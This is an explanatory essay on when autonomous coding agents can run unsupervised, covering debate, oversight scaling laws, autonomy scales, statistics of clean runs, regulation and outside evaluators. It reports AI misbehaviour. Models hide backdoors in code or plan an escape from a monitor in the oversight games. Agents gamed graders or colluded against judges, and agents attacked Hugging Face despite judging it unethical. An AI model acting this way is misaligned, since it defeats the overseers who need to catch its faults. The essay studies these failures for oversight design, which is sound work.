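The evidence that critiques help people find flaws predates today's agents. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that people caught about 50 per cent more flaws in a summary when they could read a model's critiques of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that the same researchers found larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise. As models improve, their critiques may therefore only keep pace with the growing difficulty of finding flaws in their work.

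Debate has had uneven results. Early experiments on reading comprehension often found that it did not make judges more accurate than simple baselines, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). But in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent on questions about a story they couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some facts that neither side could fake. Test output from a trusted machine could serve the same purpose in a debate about code.

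A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), recorded what judges believed before the debate, to separate its effect from what they already knew. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.028), but more than four judgments in ten were still wrong. Judges who felt very confident afterwards were right more often.

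The researchers also claim that the benefit carries over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Their test gives p = 1.0 for that rise, so it offers no support for the claim. When weaker models acted as judges, debate improved accuracy in some settings and reduced it in others, but mostly made no comparable difference. This matters for an overnight run because a model would have to be the judge.

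The collaborative method in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* may suit weak judges better than methods in which models try to win. The models work together to find the point their disagreement depends on and reduce it to something the judge can verify. Judges became 12.9 per cent more accurate on average, and 27.5 per cent more accurate in the best conditions. Checking one small point is also easier for a tired person than seeing through a skilled argument.

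### When the overseer is much weaker

If agents keep improving and their overseers don't, oversight that works today may stop working. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast this would happen. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a player trying to defeat the oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden opponent, who eliminates a player each night.
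- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two models and picks the correct answer.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer has to notice it. The fault counts only if the program still passes its original tests and fails on an input that the attacker has chosen.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI plans its escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to prevent it. A third model narrates what happens and decides who succeeded.

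Engels and colleagues expressed skill at each game as an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. If the overseer has rating E_G and its opponent E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. The researchers then compared each model's ratings with its general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. In principle, a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when the model can't play any better.

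How these results change as models become more capable matters most for the future. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers gained mainly by writing more backdoors that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker attackers.

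#### A ladder of overseers

One proposal is to cross a large capability gap in several steps. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each step, as in the run of twenty dependent tasks.

Suppose the system to be overseen is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. Whether a ladder helps then depends on how much the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable:

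| Overseer's lead between equals | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |

These values follow from the Elo formula. With a lead of 400 points, two small steps are safer than one large one, but further steps add more risk than they remove. Without a lead, every added step increases the risk of failure.

Engels and colleagues used the measured slopes to estimate the chance of success for a gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game:

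| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's percentage isn't directly comparable with those of the other three games. It appears far higher, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, whereas a random overseer would almost never win the other games. In all four games, the estimates fall as the gap widens.

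These estimates are extrapolations from fitted lines, and the games are simple. The models were told to deceive, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and no person served as overseer. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often a programmer would miss a fault in an agent's code. But they give a reason to expect that her accuracy will fall if the agent improves and her tools don't, and that it will fall more steeply for some kinds of work than for others.

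### What the help leaves to the person

AI critics and debaters do much of the searching for faults. With ten minutes to check each hour of agent work, the programmer can't read everything, but she can test a few specific claims. The help is most useful when a claim leads to something she can observe, such as an eleventh guess that gets through.

A reviewer who uses an AI critic still has to deal with its false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 accepted changes are wrong. A critic that flags 80 per cent of the wrong changes and 10 per cent of the correct ones will flag 128 changes, 96 of them correct. If the reviewer learns from this to dismiss flags quickly, she will also dismiss some of the 32 that are right. The critic misses the other eight wrong changes, and she may examine those less carefully than she would have without a critic.

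Debate doesn't solve this if both debaters have the same blind spot, because neither will raise a fault it can't see. Engels and colleagues add that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of arguing honestly. A critic also can't report that a change breaks a requirement nobody has told it about. If the product manager never wrote that the onboarding page must not hide the price, a critic could easily approve a page that hides it. The designer might notice the problem at a glance, because she knows what would embarrass the company.

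AI critics can check work overnight, but a human reviewer can't give a verdict until she is back. For the login repair, this only causes a delay, as long as the loop holds the change until morning. But if an agent copies the customer database to an outside service at 3 a.m., a review the next morning is too late to prevent it.

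## Whether a goal without a grader should ever run unattended

If the loop holds the login repair until morning, a person gets the last word on work that has already passed the tests. A prize-winning novel has no tests, and one person's verdict on it may not be worth much. The simplest policy is never to leave an agent alone with such a goal. The argument for that policy goes like this:

1. When nobody watches a run, people can trust its result only as much as they trust its grader.
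2. Some goals have no adequate grader.
3. Nobody should let an agent run unattended if they can't trust the result.
4. Therefore, nobody should let an agent pursue those goals unattended.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which is easy to leave unstated. That premise is also the easiest to doubt, because a bad result does no harm while it sits unread in a folder.

### Who holds what

Macedo comes close to accepting the conclusion, but he rules out only loops for goals of pure judgment. He also advises against a loop when the result of one turn wouldn't change the next action, since a single run would do. An agent that writes three versions of the onboarding page and then stops is not in a loop in this sense, and it needs no check to tell it when to stop. An agent could therefore still work overnight on a goal that is "not loopable".

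Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, argues that an agent should get only as much autonomy as there is "back pressure" to regulate it. The term covers whatever can stop or correct an agent, such as type checks, tests, sandbox limits, audit logs and monitors. With enough back pressure, people can leave the inner loop, in which the agent investigates, writes and tests. They still set the constraints, sample the output, and use the evidence to decide whether the work goes into use.

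Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reject fully autonomous agents however good their graders are. They rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls. At the fourth level, the model chooses which of the developers' functions to run and when. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes and executes new code. They reviewed product pages, industry surveys and news reports for effects on 14 values, such as privacy and safety. They conclude that the risks grow as users give up control, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

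It is hard to tell which agents this excludes. By their table of levels, almost every coding agent is fully autonomous, because it writes code and runs it. In the text, they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", so a login agent that works inside a sandbox would not count as fully autonomous. Their review identifies kinds of risk without measuring their size, and it also lists benefits that grow with autonomy, such as efficiency.

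Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This shows the value of having someone there, but those people also had a second source to check, which someone supervising an agent with an ungradable goal does not have.

Mitchell and colleagues also summarise the case for full autonomy. Supporters hope that fully autonomous systems would help us understand human intelligence or compensate for human error, and that very general AI could help to end hunger. These are reasons to build capable systems, but they don't bear much on whether to run an agent unattended today.

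Abenhaïm argues for freer use on more practical grounds. Beyond a certain size, he says, no reviewer can keep all the dependencies of a change in mind, so review is no longer a realistic safeguard and control has to come earlier, from a written specification. This view has some support from the software firm that reviewed a shrinking share of its changes and detected no damage.

### Letting the work wait for a reviewer

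An agent can work overnight on a goal that no machine can grade if nobody uses the result until a person has judged it. The company's designer can't write down what makes a good onboarding page, but she can look at three versions in the morning and pick one or reject them all. That makes her the grader. The second premise is therefore true only of goals that neither a machine nor a person can judge, and there are far fewer of those.

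Waiting doesn't help with harm that happens during the run, like the copying of the customer database. The designer also needs enough time and skill to tell good work from bad.

During a long run, a wrong choice made early can affect everything after it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests having people read the work as the agents produce it and intervene only when they find a problem. The agents never have to wait, and errors have less time to spread. But somebody has to be awake, which removes part of the reason for running overnight.

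### Keeping the hard part for a person

A team can also divide the goal. The agent can make the onboarding page faster and label its fields, which a script can check, while the designer decides whether the page sounds like the company. Macedo advises requiring human approval for the irreversible step rather than for routine ones. In the login repair, that step is releasing the new code to customers. He cites a study in which users trusted plausible-looking plans too readily, so asking people to approve every plan would waste their attention.

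The division works less well when the two parts affect each other. The agent might get the page to load in two seconds by removing the drawings that gave it its character. The designer would then have to judge a page already changed to pass the script's test, and perhaps undo the agent's changes.

Work that looks easy to grade can contain judgements that nobody grades. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another. Anyone can test whether the code runs, but the agent also decides which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation, how to interpret what happens and how to present it. Those decisions would be hard to reconstruct from the final report alone. Dividing the goal is therefore safest when a person keeps a separate decision, such as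 whether to release the code.

### Trusting a record instead of a check

The first premise is not strictly true, because the result of the acceptance formula also depends on how often the agent is right. An agent that is right 99 times in 100 would deserve a good deal of trust even without a grader.

Carlsmith calls this kind of evidence process-focused because it concerns whatever produced the work, whereas output-focused evidence concerns the work itself. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can ask about the peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it. Most judgements combine both kinds of evidence. A police investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much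 weaker evidence.

A track record still depends on graders, because somebody had to judge whether the earlier jobs went well. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent gets fewer than 5 per cent of jobs wrong, a programmer needs 59 correct jobs in a row. For fewer than 1 per cent, she needs 299. If a weak grader checked those jobs, the record is unreliable. Nobody could compile a track record for writing novels that everyone would accept.

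A record is also evidence only about jobs like those in it. Carlsmith proposes studying how well success carries over to harder jobs. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about level 3. Bowkis and colleagues accept this as one of the two leading approaches, but point out that nobody can check the prediction at the level that matters. A simpler weakness of a login record is that a new version of the model may not behave like the version that produced it.

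### Trusting the agent's character

People often trust others with work they can't judge themselves. Hardly any patients can tell whether a surgeon operated well. They rely on the surgeon's wish to operate properly, and on the courts and licensing boards if the surgeon doesn't.

An agent's character affects how good its grader has to be. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an employer's code review is good enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs he hides. The review is adequate as long as the employer has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding any. Carlsmith adds that such evidence is often available for a colleague but may be harder to get for an AI system. It is also not enough for an agent to know right from wrong, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and joined it anyway.

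Liability transfers even less well. Osmani says that agents can make choices within a policy but "cannot inherit the consequences", so a person has to answer for the work. That person can be the programmer who started the run. Her liability gives her a reason to choose goals and graders carefully and gives anyone harmed somebody to sue, but it doesn't help her tell whether the work is good. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* reports a concern among scholars that accountability for AI actions becomes harder to trace as systems become more autonomous.

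#### Agents that don't work for the grade

If character matters this much, perhaps developers should worry less about graders and more about what agents care about. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, makes a related argument in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). Suppose a developer wants an AI that makes diamonds. She builds an actor that proposes plans and a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce, and she makes the actor care about getting the highest prediction. The actor has no interest in diamonds. It prefers a plan that tricks the grader into predicting a billion diamonds to one that would produce a thousand, so it searches for the grader's mistakes.

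Turner compares two imaginary children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The child who cares about doing whatever she would rate as hard work has a reason to fool her, while the child who cares about working hard does not. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He doesn't think adding more graders fixes the design.

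Turner states two limits to this argument. It isn't an objection to grading an agent during training, because a reward can shape what an agent does without becoming the agent's goal. It also has little force when the agent can choose among only a few actions, since there is then little for it to exploit. A coding agent that can write any program has much more to exploit.

Turner's argument implies that the agent's motives matter as much as its tests in the overnight run. An agent that cares whether people can log in would treat a failing test as evidence that login may be broken, and would report the test if the test itself was wrong. With such an agent, the false-pass rate in the earlier example would have stayed at 10 per cent instead of rising to 50.

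But the mother can't tell which child she has, because both work hard while she is watching. To find out, she needs a situation in which the two would behave differently, and she has to judge what her child does. ImpossibleBench creates such a situation for coding agents with tests that no honest work can pass. This evidence about an agent's character also comes from a grader, and an agent that recognises the test could behave well only while it lasts.

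An agent can also learn a value that is slightly wrong. A model trained to care about working logins might instead care about login pages that show no error messages. Turner's argument is a good reason to stop the agent from treating the verdict as its goal, but developers still need graders to find out whether the agent learned the value they intended.

### A redesign without an oracle

Abenhaïm's 189-file redesign looks like a counterexample to the argument. It appears to work, although no existing test covered the new behaviour and nobody reviewed the code. The program, a code editor extension, had 717,725 lines, and the old code assumed that a panel stayed open while the AI was answering. Removing that assumption affected memory, the order of events, and what the user sees when the panel reopens. Abenhaïm had judged it practically infeasible to make the change by gradual rewriting.

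Several things took the place of an oracle:

- The frozen specification was the main one. The agent couldn't adjust it to fit the code, and Abenhaïm argues that this made the audits independent even though the same agent carried them out.
- The compiler, the type checker and the unit tests found errors that the agent fixed in a separate session of under an hour.
- The project's old tests, which he ran after the change, covered behaviour that was supposed to stay the same.
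- The agent's standing instructions, about 250,000 characters long, contained hundreds of rules that he had added after earlier failures.
- At the end, Abenhaïm opened the program, closed a panel in the middle of an answer and reopened it.

The new behaviour was hard to produce but easy to recognise, and anyone can compare the public versions from before and after the change. The project therefore had graders despite having no ready-made oracle, which makes it a counterexample to the claim that an agent needs existing tests. It doesn't resolve what to do with goals that nobody can judge even when the work is finished.

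Abenhaïm also stepped in between sessions, so the agent did not run unattended from start to finish. Without reading the code, Abenhaïm confirmed the scope, decided after each audit whether to continue, and approved each of the three stages in which the agent wrote the code. The agent had at first refused to write any, because half a migration would have left the program broken.

The evidence that the result is correct is also weaker than the number of audits suggests. Much of the difficulty lay in race conditions, bugs that appear only when events happen in an unlucky order. Even after about thirty sessions without a visible bug, a bug could still occur in almost one session in ten. Abenhaïm lists most of the other limits himself. This is one task with one operator, and he didn't try it with any other agent.

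A user might lose an answer or an hour's work to a bug in this program. Abenhaïm released the new version on the day he finished it, so his users shared that risk. The same procedure would need much stronger evidence if the code controlled payments.

### When the goal matters and nobody can grade it

Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, is important but hard to grade. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of it. He worries that AI could soon speed up its own development while safety work still depends on a few slow human researchers. If so, close supervision could take more time than is available.

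He divides research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, people can track a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Normal science relies on experiments and mathematics, which are harder to judge but have a good record of settling disputes. Conceptual research, like philosophy or forecasting the distant future, has neither kind of check, so people mostly have to think about whether it is right. Alignment research includes all three. An experiment that induces a model to fake good behaviour is normal science, while deciding what such results imply for a far more capable system is partly conceptual.

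Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental part first, then use much of the automated labour to improve the methods for grading the rest. He thinks this has a real chance of working. He also says it could plausibly fail even if the AI systems aren't secretly working against the researchers, because they may flatter their evaluators, cheat, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think that such a plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as inferring from indirect measurements how a model will behave once people rely on it, or combining many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake. Suppose each of five tests has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests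 are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rest on the same false assumption, all five will miss it once in five. Even if each test's stated uncertainty is correct, the overall assessment will be wrong if nobody notices the shared assumption.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file `scheming_test.py`.

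In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light, but eventually gave up the idea. People might discover a false assurance about a powerful AI system only after its release, when the harm has already happened. Carlsmith agrees that a failed safety assessment may not allow a second try. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *can we safely automate alignment research*, contrasts this with research that makes AI more capable, which people can ultimately measure by something as plain as revenue.

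The disagreement is mainly about whether experiments can improve the graders before anyone has to depend on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training on tasks that are easier to check and developing better oversight methods, but consider both problems unsolved. Neither side has an experiment that settles the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues' concern applies most strongly to relying on the agents' conclusions. An agent can run a hundred experiments overnight without endangering anyone if it stays within its limits and no one treats the results as proof of safety. Waiting for a reviewer helps much less with the decision to release a system, because the reviewer may be unable to tell a good assessment from a bad one.

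### A rule for deciding

For ordinary work, the decision can be a matter of cost. Let C be the cost of supervising the run, d the extra chance of an uncaught error if nobody supervises, and L the loss that such an error would cause. Then leave the agent alone if

C > d × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that supervision costs $200. The chance of an uncaught error is 4 per cent without supervision and 1.5 per cent with it, so d is 2.5 percentage points. If an error would cost $5,000, going without supervision adds an expected loss of $125, and the programmer should go home. If an error would cost $100,000, it adds $2,500, and she should stay or pay somebody else to. The two options cost the same when an error would cost $8,000.

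This is again the comparison between the cost of a review and the loss it prevents. None of the works cited above states it in this form. The closest measure is the cost per accepted change, which Macedo recommends. It divides total spending by the number of changes that pass verification. It can reveal a loop that wastes money, but it counts a false pass as a success, so she can't use it to decide whether to run the loop unattended.

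The rule can lead to a bad decision when supervision is poor. If the person watching would catch almost nothing, d is close to zero, and following the rule means leaving the agent alone even when L is large. Whoever is deciding should then also consider a better grader, or not doing the job. In the $100,000 case, supervision cuts the expected loss from $4,000 to $1,500 and costs $200, so if the repair is worth only $1,000 to the company, neither option is worth taking.

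#### Where the rule fails

Expected loss is a poor guide to irreversible harm. A 20 per cent chance of losing $5,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $1,000, but a company with $2 million in the bank could survive only the $5,000 loss. If it takes the second risk on 1,000 nights, it has about a 10 per cent chance of going bankrupt. Some losses, such as a death or the disclosure of medical records, also can't be given a meaningful price.

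The rule also fails when other people bear the loss. Even if the programmer adds the customers' losses to L, the customers never agreed to the risk, and saving her company $200 doesn't compensate them.

The most common problem is that nobody knows d. With a loss of $100,000, the rule's answer changes when d is 0.2 percentage points. Since d can't be larger than the total chance of an uncaught error, the programmer could show that it is small enough by letting the agent do about 1,500 similar jobs and finding no uncaught errors. With a loss of $5,000, 74 jobs would be enough. She can't run this test for a goal of pure judgment, because nobody can say which results are errors. The rule is therefore least useful for the goals that the original argument was about.

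She can still decide without knowing d if she can limit the loss. The expected loss can't exceed the worst possible loss, however likely an error is, so she can leave the agent alone if the worst possible loss is less than the cost of supervision. For example, an agent that writes a novel in a sandbox with a $50 spending cap can at worst waste $50 and produce a bad novel. Paying someone to watch it all night would cost more. This assumes that the sandbox contains the agent and that someone reads the novel before anyone publishes it, because the agent's own report that the novel is good enough would still be worthless.

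The same reasoning justifies letting an agent draft a safety assessment overnight, but not relying on that assessment to release a powerful AI system, because nobody can limit the loss after the release.

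## Who may let an agent run unattended, and on what evidence

Nobody outside the programmer's company has to approve her overnight run. She needs only a coding agent, auto mode and the access she already has. Her employer can restrict the tools she uses, and the owner of a computer can restrict what runs on it. In the system Thareja and colleagues built for shared scientific computers, every session gets a fresh credential tied to the user's identity, and an institution can switch off any agent.

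These controls determine what an agent can access and who is responsible for it, but they don't require evidence that the login tests are any good. Several researchers and developers have therefore proposed autonomy scales that require an agent to meet some condition before it may work with less supervision.

### What each scale requires

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The programmer asleep at home has even less control than an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

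One proposal is for an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own private tests. In one such test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen accuracy threshold, a person on standby approves its actions, then advises it, and so on. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach the threshold.

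Feng and colleagues do not specify the threshold, and a benchmark's grader determines whether the agent has reached it. If the grader gives many false passes, an unreliable agent could reach the highest level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to classify agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels.

The loop readiness levels come from a public collection of loop designs by Cobus Greyling. Lulla and colleagues describe them as running from a documented plan (L0) through a loop that only reports (L1) to unattended operation (L3). A copy of the project's instructions on codeKK recommends L3 "only after the verifier has been right for a week". The project's own page, cobusgreyling, also requires saved state, cost tracking and proven activity for L3.

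This scale rightly makes the grader's record a condition, but a week is very little evidence. Suppose a loop runs once a night and the agent gets 95 per cent of its jobs right. A grader that approves everything would then have about a 70 per cent chance of being right all week. A useful trial has to include enough wrong work to test whether the grader catches it.

Khan and K S propose five levels for coding agents, with conditions they call evidence gates. At L2, an agent may hand back edits without approval of each step, and a person reviews only what lacks verification. At L3, several agents may build on each other's work, and at least 95 per cent of the tasks an agent reports as complete should have a check that ran after the last edit. Khan and K S measured 42 per cent in their own 45 sessions. At L4, the agent may merge and release code within a policy. This requires results confirmed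 by an oracle, a signed record of where each piece of work came from, a log that others can replay, and automatic demotion if the agent gets worse.

Their prototype can't yet enforce these gates, because it detects that a check ran but not whether it passed. A failed test therefore still counts as proof. The program that looks for checks also mislabelled one of the 30 episodes that Khan and K S audited from those it had marked as verified. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 15 per cent, so the program isn't accurate enough to confirm a target of 95 per cent.

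#### A promotion rule based on corrections

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give the most explicit rule for moving between levels. Their agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. It first observes, then writes drafts in isolation, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally works alone under monitoring. For a window of N consecutive outputs, let ρ be the share that the person had to correct. From the isolated drafts onwards, the agent moves up only if

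- ρ is lower than it was three windows earlier
- ρ is at or below a fixed limit
- enough outputs in the window reach a minimum score, if the system has a validated way to score them
- a person explicitly authorises the promotion.

The system needs no authorisation to move a skill down a level. It does so when ρ rises above a second limit or when the work differs too much from what the agent has seen before.

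The first condition blocks the promotion of an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago, because the agent can't improve on that record. A more serious weakness, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that few corrections may reflect a careless reviewer rather than a good agent.

Suppose an agent always gets 10 of every 50 outputs wrong. At first the reviewer catches nine of the errors, so ρ is 18 per cent. Three windows later she is busy and catches two, so ρ is 4 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, the agent now meets both conditions on corrections, although its work has not improved.

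Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, in which somebody occasionally plants known mistakes for the reviewer to find. If the reviewer catches a share c of them, the true share of wrong work is roughly ρ/c. In the example, she would catch about two planted mistakes in ten, so the estimate would be 4 per cent divided by 0.2, which gives the correct 20 per cent.

The same weakness affects demotion. Once the agent works alone, people intervene only in exceptional cases, so ρ will probably fall even if the agent gets worse. The seeded checks therefore have to continue after promotion, when they are easiest to drop.

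Weber and Taneja, who work at the company Pheo, have not tested whether agents promoted by this rule deserve the promotion. Their trial used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and measured the quality of the answers with a model judge.

| Scale | Main evidence for the highest level | Does anyone test the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Tests by an outside body of how much help the agent needs | Not required |
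| Loop readiness levels | A verifier that was right for a week, and recent activity | Yes, but briefly |
| Khan and K S | Results confirmed by an oracle, and a log others can replay | They audited the program that looks for checks |
| Weber and Taneja | Few and falling corrections, and a person's authorisation | Recommended, with planted mistakes |

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, describe another four stages and base progress through them on "demonstrated reliability", but they don't say how reliable an agent must be. Working out how much evidence would demonstrate a given reliability requires statistics.

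### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails in a share r of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n clean runs, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. It therefore takes about 300 clean runs to show a rate below 1 per cent. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

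But the programmer sees only the failures her grader catches. If the grader has a false-pass rate of f, the rate of visible failures is r(1 − f), and the limit on the true failure rate becomes

r ≈ 3 / (n(1 − f))

If a grader misses half of all failures, 300 runs with no detected failure show only that the agent fails less than 2 per cent of the time. The last two rows of the table use false-pass rates from the earlier studies of reviewers.

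| Grader | False-pass rate | Highest plausible failure rate after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed to show less than 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 1% | 300 |
| The login tests | 10% | 1.1% | 330 |
| Misses half of all failures | 50% | 2% | 600 |
| The best model reviewer in BOBA-Bench | 77% | 4.3% | 1,300 |
| The paid testers who approved commands | 86% | 7.1% | 2,100 |

Testing the grader first therefore often takes less work than collecting more runs. The programmer's test with 20 planted faults could not rule out a false-pass rate of 28 per cent, and at that rate the limit after 300 runs would rise from 1.1 to 1.4 per cent.

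A good agent can easily fail this test. An agent that fails in only 0.5 per cent of its runs has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The programmer could instead allow one failure in about 475 runs, or two in about 630. Either standard would give the same assurance as no failures in 300.

She has to choose one of these rules before she starts, and she must count every run, not just the longest streak without a failure. If she restarts the count after each failure, even a poor agent will eventually complete 300 runs in a row without failing. An agent that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time needs about 1,900 runs on average to do so.

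### When the count starts again

The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failing. That may not hold for a new model version, whose failure rate may be quite different, as the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 in BOBA-Bench showed. An upgrade can also raise the failure rate, and the old record doesn't show whether it has. For this reason, a certificate in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would lapse when the model, its tools or its surroundings change, though it could be renewed faster after a minor update.

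At one run a night, 300 clean runs take ten months, and the vendor may well replace the model before then. A company can save time by keeping its old jobs, with an oracle for each, and having every new version repeat them. Khan and K S propose such replays after upgrades. The count of clean runs still restarts with each version, but the replays take computing time instead of months of waiting. However, if the old code is public, a new model may have learned the solutions in training, which would inflate its results.

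A new kind of task also needs its own count of runs. If only 30 of the 300 clean runs involved code that handles passwords, the programmer can conclude only that the agent fails at such code less than about 10 per cent of the time. The overall figure of 1 per cent is correct for the mixture of jobs in the record, but the agent could fail much more often at the most dangerous ones.

A self-driving vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which there is evidence that it is safe. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe the associated standard, which requires a vehicle to detect that it has left this domain and switch to a safe fallback. They want similar graded certification for agents in power grids and other critical systems. For a coding agent, the fallback could be to stop and wait for a person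 when a job differs from those in its record, though someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

### What laws and frameworks require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. As Khan and K S summarise it, overseers must be able to understand a system's output, decide not to use it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 14 sets no limit on how many mistakes overseers may miss, although people often miss most of them.

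It is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from camera images. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule sets no accuracy standard for the checkers, and two people can make the same mistake.

The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that repairs a login page is normally in neither group, so Article 14 would not apply to it even after those dates.

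A Singapore government agency published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in 2026. It recommends testing agents before use and getting human approval at important points. Weber and Taneja describe such frameworks as high-level, meaning they don't specify how an agent moves from one level of autonomy to the next.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire an independent auditor. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026, goes further. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

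| Rule | Binding? | Who or what checks | How good must the checker be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from the postponed dates | A person | Able to understand and stop the system, but with no maximum error rate |
| Singapore's framework | No | A person and tests | No error rate |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for the largest developers | Third parties, if the developer uses any | No error rate |
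| White House accord | No | An outside auditor | No settled standard |

Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that the AI Act and two widely used management standards, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, set goals for oversight but don't prescribe how to govern an agent as its autonomy increases. A company could follow all three without measuring how often its graders accept wrong work.

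### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

In addition to the accord, Anthropic committed in September to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people misuse its models. Outside evaluators can read such material and publish their conclusions.

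The first arrangement began in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators start with less access and need approval to publish.

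OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. It presents their work as a complement to its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run |
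| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, with no publication of results about internal models |
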